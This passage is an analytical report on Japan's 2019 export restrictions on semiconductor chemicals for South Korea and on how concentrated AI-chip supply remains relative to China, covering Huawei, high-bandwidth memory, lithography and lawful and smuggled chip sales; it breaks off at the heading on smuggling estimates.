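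## Japan's 2019 restrictions on semiconductor chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan, the target of the 2010 rare earth stoppage, began requiring a separate licence for each contract to sell South Korea three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Within a year, Korean companies were no longer buying most of their hydrogen fluoride from Japan, and in 2022 they were still buying very little there. But Japanese firms still make nearly all the photoresist, another of the three chemicals, for the most advanced chips.

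### The three chemicals

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to clean silicon wafers, the discs on which they build chips, and to strip away unwanted layers. It has to be extremely pure because traces of other elements can ruin a chip. A photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that transfers a circuit's pattern onto the wafer, and the most advanced chips need one that works with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, heat-resistant plastic that can replace glass in flexible displays.

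*The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) cites press reports that Japan made 70 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking and about 90 per cent of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Goodman, Kim and VerWey could not verify the polyimide figure. In 2018 Japan supplied about 42 per cent of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports by value and over 90 per cent of its photoresist imports. Estimates of Japan's share of Korea's fluorinated polyimide imports range from 21 to 94 per cent, because some of the customs categories used include many other plastics.

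Japan's strength in hydrogen fluoride lay in purification. China led production of the crude chemical, which Japanese companies imported and refined. Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China than from Japan, but the Chinese product was too impure for advanced chips. Japan's 42 per cent share therefore understates how much Korean chipmakers relied on Japanese supply.

### Licences rather than a ban

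Japan's trade ministry (METI) set out the new rules in *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019). From 4 July, exporters could no longer sell the three products to Korea under a bulk licence, which covers repeated shipments for about three years. They had to apply for an individual licence for each contract and report who would use the product. The rules also covered the technology for making the chemicals. Japan removed Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations on 28 August (CISTEC, *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls*, 2019). The removal affected many more goods, but exporters could still get a stricter kind of bulk licence for most of them.

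In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered several Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims.

The Korean government called the restrictions retaliation for the court rulings. Japan said that trust between the two governments had broken down and that "inappropriate" incidents, which it refused to describe, had occurred in exports to Korea. A Japanese official quoted by Kageyama and Kim said, "It is not a retaliatory measure."

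The fullest defence of Japan's position is *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019) by CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental body that specialises in export controls. It points out that Korean companies sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their own factories in China in 2018, a year in which Japan exported 36,800 tonnes to Korea. The Korean government had approved these shipments, but the Japanese licences were for use in Korea. The shipments were therefore diversion in the strict sense, although the chemical stayed within the same companies.

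The restrictions were much narrower than the list of three products suggests. CISTEC explains that they covered only EUV photoresists and polyimides for certain new uses, which together made up less than 1 per cent of the quantities traded. Hydrogen fluoride got closer scrutiny because it can also be used to make chemical weapons. Officials took about 15 days to approve polyimide, 30 to 40 for EUV photoresist and 50 to 90 for hydrogen fluoride gas. By the start of November, they had not approved any liquid hydrogen fluoride. Kwon reported in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* that Morita Chemical, a Japanese supplier, resumed exporting the liquid on 8 January 2020.

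Japan restored bulk licences for all three products in March 2023. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) reports that Korea had improved its export controls and would withdraw its complaint to the World Trade Organization. Korea returned to the list of trusted destinations that July, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

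### Hydrogen fluoride

The best study of the trade data is Makioka and Zhang (2024), *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*. It compares Japan's exports of the three products to Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries, to separate the effect of the licences from general changes in demand. On this measure, hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, while exports of the other two products did not fall noticeably.

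Korea imported $66.9 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, gives $36.3 million for 2019 and $9.4 million for 2020. Imports recovered slightly during the chip boom of 2021, but were down to $8.3 million in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. The same article gives Japan's share of Korean imports of all three products:

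| Product | 2019 | 2022 | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Korean producers, after an early rise in imports from Taiwan |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | A partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and later a Korean producer |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Korean producers |

The figures for 2019 include six months under the new rules, so they understate how much hydrogen fluoride Korea had been buying from Japan.

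Korean companies replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride with their own. In January 2020 the Korean government announced that Soulbrain, a chemical company, could mass-produce the liquid at very high purity. Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023) puts the purity at 99.9999999999 per cent, close to what the leading Japanese producer advertised. Samsung said in September 2020 that it had started using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Soulbrain's sales roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022.

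Some of the apparent replacement came from Japanese firms producing outside Japan. Mizuho Bank found that their share of the world market for liquid hydrofluoric acid held up better than their exports to Korea, partly because a joint venture in Korea was carrying out the last stage of production. At least one producer in Taiwan also had Japanese ties.

Korea has succeeded mainly with liquid hydrogen fluoride. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan still dominates supply of the gas, which advanced chips need. It also reports that Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride fell from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024. The 2018 figure matches imports from all countries, so at least a third of the fall must have been in imports from countries other than Japan. That suggests Korean production increased, though lower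 prices could also have contributed to the fall.

Korean producers still depend on foreign raw material. In 2023 Korea got 47.5 per cent of its fluorite, the mineral used to make hydrogen fluoride, from China, according to The Korea Times (2024).

### Photoresist and polyimide

South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan rose to $45 million in July 2019, from a monthly average of $25 million in 2018, probably because buyers were stocking up. Its imports from Belgium then rose more than tenfold in value but much less in weight, which suggests that it had begun buying a far more expensive product there. EUV photoresist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150 a kilogram in 2018.

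The Belgian supplier was a joint venture between the Japanese photoresist maker JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC. JSR could supply Samsung from Belgium without a Japanese export licence. Belgium had provided less than 1 per cent of Korea's photoresist imports in 2018, so a tenfold rise would explain most of the fall in Japan's share by 2022. Trade statistics record such sales as Belgian, although JSR part-owned the plant.

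Mizuho Bank classified suppliers by the location of their headquarters and found that Japanese firms held the entire EUV photoresist market in both 2019 and 2021. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a Japanese company, began producing EUV photoresist in Korea in 2021. The American company DuPont announced a photoresist plant in Korea in January 2020, and Korea's Dongjin Semichem started mass production at the end of 2022. Japan supplied 65.4 per cent of Korea's photoresist imports in 2024, according to SemiMedia. Korean progress has been in older types of photoresist, and three Japanese firms still hold 97 per cent of the EUV market.

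The polyimide figures are weak evidence of the restrictions' effect, because most of the trade they cover was exempt. The Korean companies Kolon Industries and SKC have set up their own production, and Japan's share of imports fell by about ten percentage points between 2019 and 2022. But the share hardly changed in the first two years, according to Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*.

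### The cost to each country

A complete halt could have been very expensive for Korea. Goodman and colleagues estimated that each month Korea imported about $33.6 million of the three products from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of the chips and display parts that might need them. The possible loss of exports was therefore about 250 times the value of the inputs.

Korean factories kept running under the restrictions. In October 2019 the Korean trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production, even though it was contesting the restrictions at the World Trade Organization. Kim's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions* cites a Korean chamber of commerce survey in which 84 per cent of firms reported no damage a year after the restrictions began.

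Makioka and Zhang found a fall in Korean chip exports in the last quarter of 2019, but they could not separate it from a worldwide slump in memory chips. Korean imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany had also fallen by more than 97 per cent in the previous quarter, possibly because companies postponed deliveries until they were sure of having the chemicals. Any harm was temporary. In the first ten months of 2026 Korea exported $396.8 billion of chips, according to ETNews' *[ET단상] 수출 1조달러, 반도체와 소재·부품·장비가 함께 쓴 기록* (2026), compared with about $116 billion in all of 2018.

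In-gyo Jeong, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Economy that Korean buyers had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100. Even a 20 per cent premium on all three products would have come to less than $7 million a month, or about 0.08 per cent of the exports at risk.

The Japanese exporters' losses are easier to see. Kwon reported that sales at Stella Chemifa, a hydrogen fluoride maker, fell by 21 per cent in one quarter and its operating profit fell by 88 per cent. Makioka and Zhang followed four Japanese chemical companies whose combined sales at home fell by about 15 per cent between 2018 and 2021. Sales by their Korean affiliates were 56 per cent higher in 2019–21 than in 2016–18. With so few companies, these figures cannot isolate the effect of the restrictions, but they are consistent with production moving to Korea. When that happens, a Japanese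 owner keeps some of the profit, but the Japanese government can no longer stop a finished shipment at the border.

### Why Korea replaced one product and not the other

One interpretation of this episode is that a country loses a chokepoint by using it. Mizuho Bank argues that Korean chipmakers had known about their dependence since at least the Japanese earthquake of 2011, but did little because imports were efficient and testing a substitute meant stopping a working production line. The restrictions gave them a reason to accept that disruption. Mizuho did not expect Japanese hydrogen fluoride exports to recover after 2023, because the chipmakers had no reason to repeat the tests to return to a Japanese supplier. Their reluctance to change materials now protects the Korean supplier Soulbrain, as it had previously protected Japanese firms.

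The other reading is that Korea reduced its dependence on Japanese suppliers only where this was easy. Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* summarises a June 2022 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which said that Korean efforts had stalled and the supply chain between the two countries was intact. This reading fits photoresist better than hydrogen fluoride.

Much of the difference comes from what a new supplier has to achieve. For hydrogen fluoride the main hurdle is purity, which a producer can measure and work towards before it has a customer. A photoresist maker has to adjust its formula to each customer's process. According to Goodman and colleagues, a chipmaker tests samples and asks for changes, which can take weeks or months. It then needs several more months to confirm that the supplier can deliver consistent quality in volume. Even a nominally identical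 photoresist from another company has to go through the whole process. Chipmakers also had few EUV photoresist suppliers to test. DuPont and Germany's Merck had stopped developing it and would have needed several years to restart their research and begin production.

In normal times the low value of the inputs also protects existing suppliers, because a chipmaker would save little by switching to a cheaper chemical and could lose a great deal of output if the new one were faulty. Once the supply is in doubt, the chipmaker can easily afford a second source.

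Japan applied the restrictions unevenly. It held up liquid hydrogen fluoride for months but approved EUV photoresist in five or six weeks, and in December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. Korean companies therefore had the strongest reason to replace liquid hydrogen fluoride, which was also the easiest product to replace. Under equal pressure, they would probably have needed years to replace EUV photoresist because of the technical obstacles, but the evidence cannot confirm this.

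Korean subsidies are also hard to assess. In August 2019 the government named 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years on making them at home. It later expanded the list to 338. Edaily's *‘깜깜이’ 소부장 핵심전략기술, 지속적 확대에도 성과 확인 지표 전무* (2026) reported in October that the programme still had no indicators for measuring its results.

Lengthy customer testing can protect a supplier, as with underfill, a resin that fills the gaps between stacked memory chips. Korea leads the world in the memory stacks that AI servers need, and Korean companies already offer samples of the resin. But most mass-production recipes still specify Japanese material, according to 이 (2026), in *[ET톡]한국산 HBM, 그사이 '한 줄'은 일본산*.

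A complete refusal to sell EUV photoresist would have been much harder for Korea to withstand. Photoresists keep for only three to six months, so a large stockpile would not have helped for long. But Japan could not have cut off the supply through export licences alone, because JSR or the Belgian government would also have had to stop sales from the plant in Belgium.

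## Making AI chips: is supply still concentrated enough?

The EUV photoresist that Korean companies could not replace is used to make the world's most advanced chips, and most of the other inputs to those chips also come from a few firms. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier of AI accelerators, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute this year as Nvidia, the leading American one. Supply is therefore still concentrated enough to leave China with a small share of new compute. Chinese output is growing, however, and a shortage of memory currently limits it more than a shortage of factories does.

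### From design to finished accelerator

A designer such as Nvidia sends a layout to a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The manufacturer prints the layout onto silicon wafers with lithography machines and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that they can feed data to the processor very quickly. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished accelerators.

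The HHI figures below are Akimitsu's, and most of the estimates of China's position are Epoch AI's.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration | Governments with most authority | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google and others | Nvidia uses about 52% of the world's HBM | United States | Many designers, with chips 3–4 years behind |
| EUV lithography | ASML | HHI 10,000 | Netherlands, United States | A prototype, with production likely after 2030 |
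| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as its main rivals | TSMC makes Nvidia's chips | Taiwan, United States | About half TSMC's transistor density until at least 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HHI 4,174 | South Korea, United States | 3–4 years behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | HHI 8,100 | Taiwan | Experienced in ordinary packaging, weaker in the largest packages |

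With only three firms, the memory score implies that the largest has about 57 per cent of the market if the other two have equal shares.

Design has the lowest barrier to entry. At least seven Chinese companies sold accelerators in 2025, and their main weakness is software. AI developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

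Fabrication and memory need far more capital. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. But money alone does not produce working chips, as the Soviet factories showed.

### Controls on chips, memory and machines

Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales to China of accelerators as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. It also stops Chinese designers from having such chips made at TSMC. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It has since agreed to license some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of 2026.

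These rules would soon achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Since September 2023 it has also required export licences for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation of lithography. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. The United States restricts what its own toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, can sell to China.

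Countries' export control lists do not match. Stacking chips requires etching tiny vertical channels through the silicon. Epoch AI reports that export controls cover Lam Research's machines for this step but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. A Chinese factory that cannot buy from Lam Research can buy from Tokyo Electron, so the American rule mostly costs Lam Research a sale. The machines that bond stacked chips are largely uncontrolled, even though the few main suppliers are European.

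### Lithography and SMIC's factories

China's own lithography industry is still tiny. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that Chinese firms have begun limited production of immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Chinese toolmakers have done better in etching and deposition. James found that they now outsell the American company KLA in those two fields, although KLA mainly sells inspection equipment.

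Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It had made no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. The source produced 15 watts, whereas commercial machines use hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the machine. *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography. Epoch AI does not expect this technology to supply factories before 2030.

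Until then SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to print its finest circuits with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Both companies plan denser processes, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead.

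SMIC does not publish its yield, but Huawei's recent designs suggest that yield is a problem. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. The share of dies without defects falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same density of defects, the yield would be about 18 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre die and 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre one, so Huawei's smaller dies would roughly double the yield. The real yields may be higher or lower, but Huawei would still have an incentive to make its dies smaller.

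Smaller dies also make a weaker chip. Epoch AI measures accelerators in H100 equivalents (H100e), which are a chip's rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Its totals imply that an Ascend 910C is about 0.79 H100e and an Ascend 950 about 0.5. Many of the dies in the 910C came from TSMC, through a front company, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The comparison is imperfect because the 950 can use a faster, less precise number format that the 910C lacks. Still, a company trying to catch up would not normally release a slower flagship, and the most likely reason for this one is the loss of access to TSMC's factories.

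Nvidia's B300 is rated at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's 950 on the least precise calculations, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times next year. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, and plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Chips at opposite ends of such a large system have to share slower connections, so its total rated speed overstates what many programs will achieve.

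### Memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions took effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so they had enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Stockpiling therefore postponed much of the control's effect by nearly two years, and it helps explain why forecasts of China's AI chip production in 2025 were too low. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Huawei alone shipped about 800,000.

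Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 output by the memory each chip uses. The last column converts Epoch AI's unit figures to H100 equivalents (H100e), at 0.79 and 0.5 per chip.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
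| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Huawei's 950PR is a substitute like those German industry found for ball bearings. An AI model first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer, which requires fast memory. Huawei built the 950PR for the first task, where slower memory matters less, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Half of its accelerators this year can therefore do without the controlled input, but they are less useful for generating answers.

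The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. They depend on CXMT, China's largest HBM maker, increasing production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Yet *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either a Chinese factory is making more than outsiders can confirm, or foreign memory is still filling the gap. These two possibilities have opposite implications for how long the control will last.

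Estimates of how long CXMT needs also conflict. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* cites analysts who put it three to four years behind the leaders. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, though its foreign rivals have already moved beyond that generation. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that the product was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production this year. Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* relays a different Korean report that CXMT plans to set aside about 60,000 wafers for HBM3. If that figure is monthly, it is double what Epoch AI assumes, though the wafers add nothing to supply until the product passes its tests.

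Some of the delay comes from Beijing's own policy. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists requirements to use Chinese suppliers, alongside technical barriers, as a reason for late mass production. But those requirements could also make the industry harder to cut off later.

Rising prices suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of its 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays a September Reuters report. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent, and the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports a steeper rise of 60 per cent for the 950DT, which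 Huawei blamed on tight component supplies.

The new price removes one of Huawei's few advantages. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, which would give it as much memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At $37,255, it offers about half the B300's memory speed per dollar and about a sixth of its computing speed per dollar. Export controls and a global memory shortage both contribute to the higher price. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the planned memory of its next flagship. But Nvidia can compete for the output of all three leading suppliers, while Huawei cannot lawfully buy from any of them.

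### A larger share of a smaller market

Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's market for AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese suppliers now lead. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, that foreign companies' share of the Chinese AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 per cent and Chinese internet companies' own designs 23 per cent. By August it expected Chinese accelerators to take 90 per cent of the market.

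Chinese suppliers' share of their domestic market can rise because they make more chips or because foreign chips stop arriving. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives unit figures that can be used to roughly separate the two causes. China bought about 4 million accelerators in 2025. The American firms Nvidia and AMD supplied 2.2 million and 160,000 of them. Chinese suppliers shipped about 1.64 million, or 41 per cent, including 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from Alibaba's chip company and 116,000 from Cambricon.

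TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese accelerators to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese accelerators grow by 83 per cent, they will reach 3 million. With foreign sales unchanged, that would raise their share of the Chinese market to 56 per cent. The remaining 34 points of the rise to 90 per cent would come from the loss of imports. If 3 million chips are 90 per cent of the market, the total is only 3.3 million, so Chinese buyers would have fewer accelerators than in 2025, and weaker ones on average.

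This calculation depends on the unit figures, and estimates of the market differ. The investment bank Bernstein puts Nvidia's share in 2025 at 40 per cent, while these shipments imply 55 per cent. If Nvidia's starting share was lower, lost imports would explain less of the change. But Chinese production increases in every estimate. DIGITIMES (2026) expected Chinese firms to ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators this year, up 136 per cent, with Huawei providing more than half.

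Those 2.12 million chips would be about 13 per cent of the world market by number, but a much smaller share of its compute. Huawei's 880,000 H100e this year compares with about 23 million for Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's accelerators alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

### An estimate with and without Chinese chips

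No official count covers all of China's AI compute, but published estimates allow a rough calculation of how much comes from Chinese chips. The figures below are in millions of H100e.

| Step | Assumption | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | The 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips were a third of the total | 2.0 |
| Huawei's part of that | 610,000 Ascend 910Cs at 0.79 each, and 300,000 older 910Bs at half that | 0.6 |
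| Other Chinese designers' part | Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI compute | 0.15 |
| Chinese chips added in 2026 | Huawei adds 0.88 and still makes 80% | 1.1 |
| Foreign chips added in 2026 | None, lawful or smuggled | 0 |
| Total at the end of 2026 without Chinese chips | 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.15 | about 1.2 |
| Total at the end of 2026 with Chinese chips | 2.0 + 1.1 | 3.1 |

The smuggling estimate and its share of China's total come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The calculation also assumes that companies install all of the year's production by December, that no old chips wear out, and that Huawei made few accelerators before late 2024.

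On these assumptions, Chinese chips multiply the country's compute by about two and a half, so they are important to China even though they are a small part of world production. DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100, so the advantage is smaller in practice. If all Chinese chips fall equally short of their ratings, they contribute 1.4 million H100e instead of 1.85 million, and China's total drops to about 2.6 million.

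Other estimates of the starting point vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but it includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese figures are much lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection for the end of 2025 that converts to about 1.05 million H100e. Official statistics may well omit smuggled chips, and removing those from the starting total of 2 million leaves 1.3 million, which is fairly close to that projection.

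"Chinese" here also means designed in China. Of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is due to make in 2026, about 380,000 depend on foreign HBM. If the unnamed source of Huawei's own HBM is also foreign, the only chips that don't depend on foreign HBM would be the 950PRs, which use slower memory and make up a separate 380,000 H100e. That is less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### Do the controls speed up their own replacement?

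The strongest argument for the controls is that they work even if forecasters have underestimated Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire tested an aggressive scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He thought the 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate, but it turned out to be about right. Even in this scenario, Huawei's compute falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and its output is also growing. A hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

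Newer figures support the direction of his argument. Huawei's unit output will nearly double this year, but Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about two and a half times a year. Since 2022, China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, including its own chips, while the United States has received 72 per cent. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

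The case against the controls starts from Nvidia's 90 per cent share before 2022. Chinese AI companies then had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software because they could buy something better. Now they have to use it, and each failure they report helps Huawei fix its products. Huawei can also spend some of the $12 billion in AI chip revenue it expects this year on its next design (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre. Korean chipmakers' switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride is a precedent for this kind of change in supplier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that scarce chips probably pushed Chinese developers towards many of the efficiency improvements they have since published.

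Scarcity also pushed Huawei to adopt a method that the controls barely restrict. It plans to stack layers of processing circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. This year's phone chip, its first to use the method, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. China can still import the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But Huawei does not plan to use stacking in its AI accelerators until 2030, because they are much larger and hotter than phone chips. Nvidia is likely to use it in its accelerators in 2028, with denser circuits.

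Hugging Face describes the link between controls and faster Chinese production as a correlation, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it now pushes companies to buy Chinese accelerators even when American ones are available. McGuire notes that Beijing refused imports of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to allow. Huawei would therefore have some protection even without American controls.

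Controls on chip sales also help Huawei by sending it Nvidia's customers, while controls on EUV machines and HBM limit how many chips it can make for them. In 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand raises its prices more than its output. Protection from Nvidia will help Huawei more once it can get enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Chinese factories can provide to Huawei, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028.

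China accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the H800 was legal, according to Epoch AI. If China could buy the same share of Nvidia's output this year, it would get 4.4 million H100e. Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million, so they would replace at most a quarter of that supply, and less if they would have made some of those chips without the controls. China's share might have fallen anyway, since American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. McGuire attributes that difference mainly to China's lack of chips, which would make it another effect of the controls.

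How long supply stays concentrated enough depends mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can make. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases its HBM production 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips that year. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, since Epoch AI expects it to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million as early as 2028. But Huawei's output would be between half and four fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026, which is enough to train and run any model that today's leading companies can build.

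## AI chips after they are sold: resale, smuggling and rented computing

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators, but in August 2024 The New York Times found almost 100 shops in China claiming to sell Nvidia chips that the United States had banned there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses counts like this one to estimate how many banned chips reach the country. After they leave the factory, chips pass through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and data centres in many countries, any of which can resell them, and the HHI for chip fabrication does not include these possible sellers.

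Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in other countries. American export controls mostly allowed this until November 2026, a gap much like the one in the 1989 ephedrine law, which did not cover tablets.

### What China may lawfully buy

After the ban on the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to meet the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, before the Commerce Department began requiring licences for them in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

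In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says that an independent American laboratory must confirm what the chips can do, and that exporters must list any remote users in China.

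The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of the licensing data in November. Companies had asked to ship over 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December and May, and the US approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received 31 per cent of the approvals. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the approved chips have roughly the same total computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

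Few of the approved H200s have reached China. A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s there. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 have entered the mainland, less than 5 per cent of the number approved.

### Estimates of smuggling

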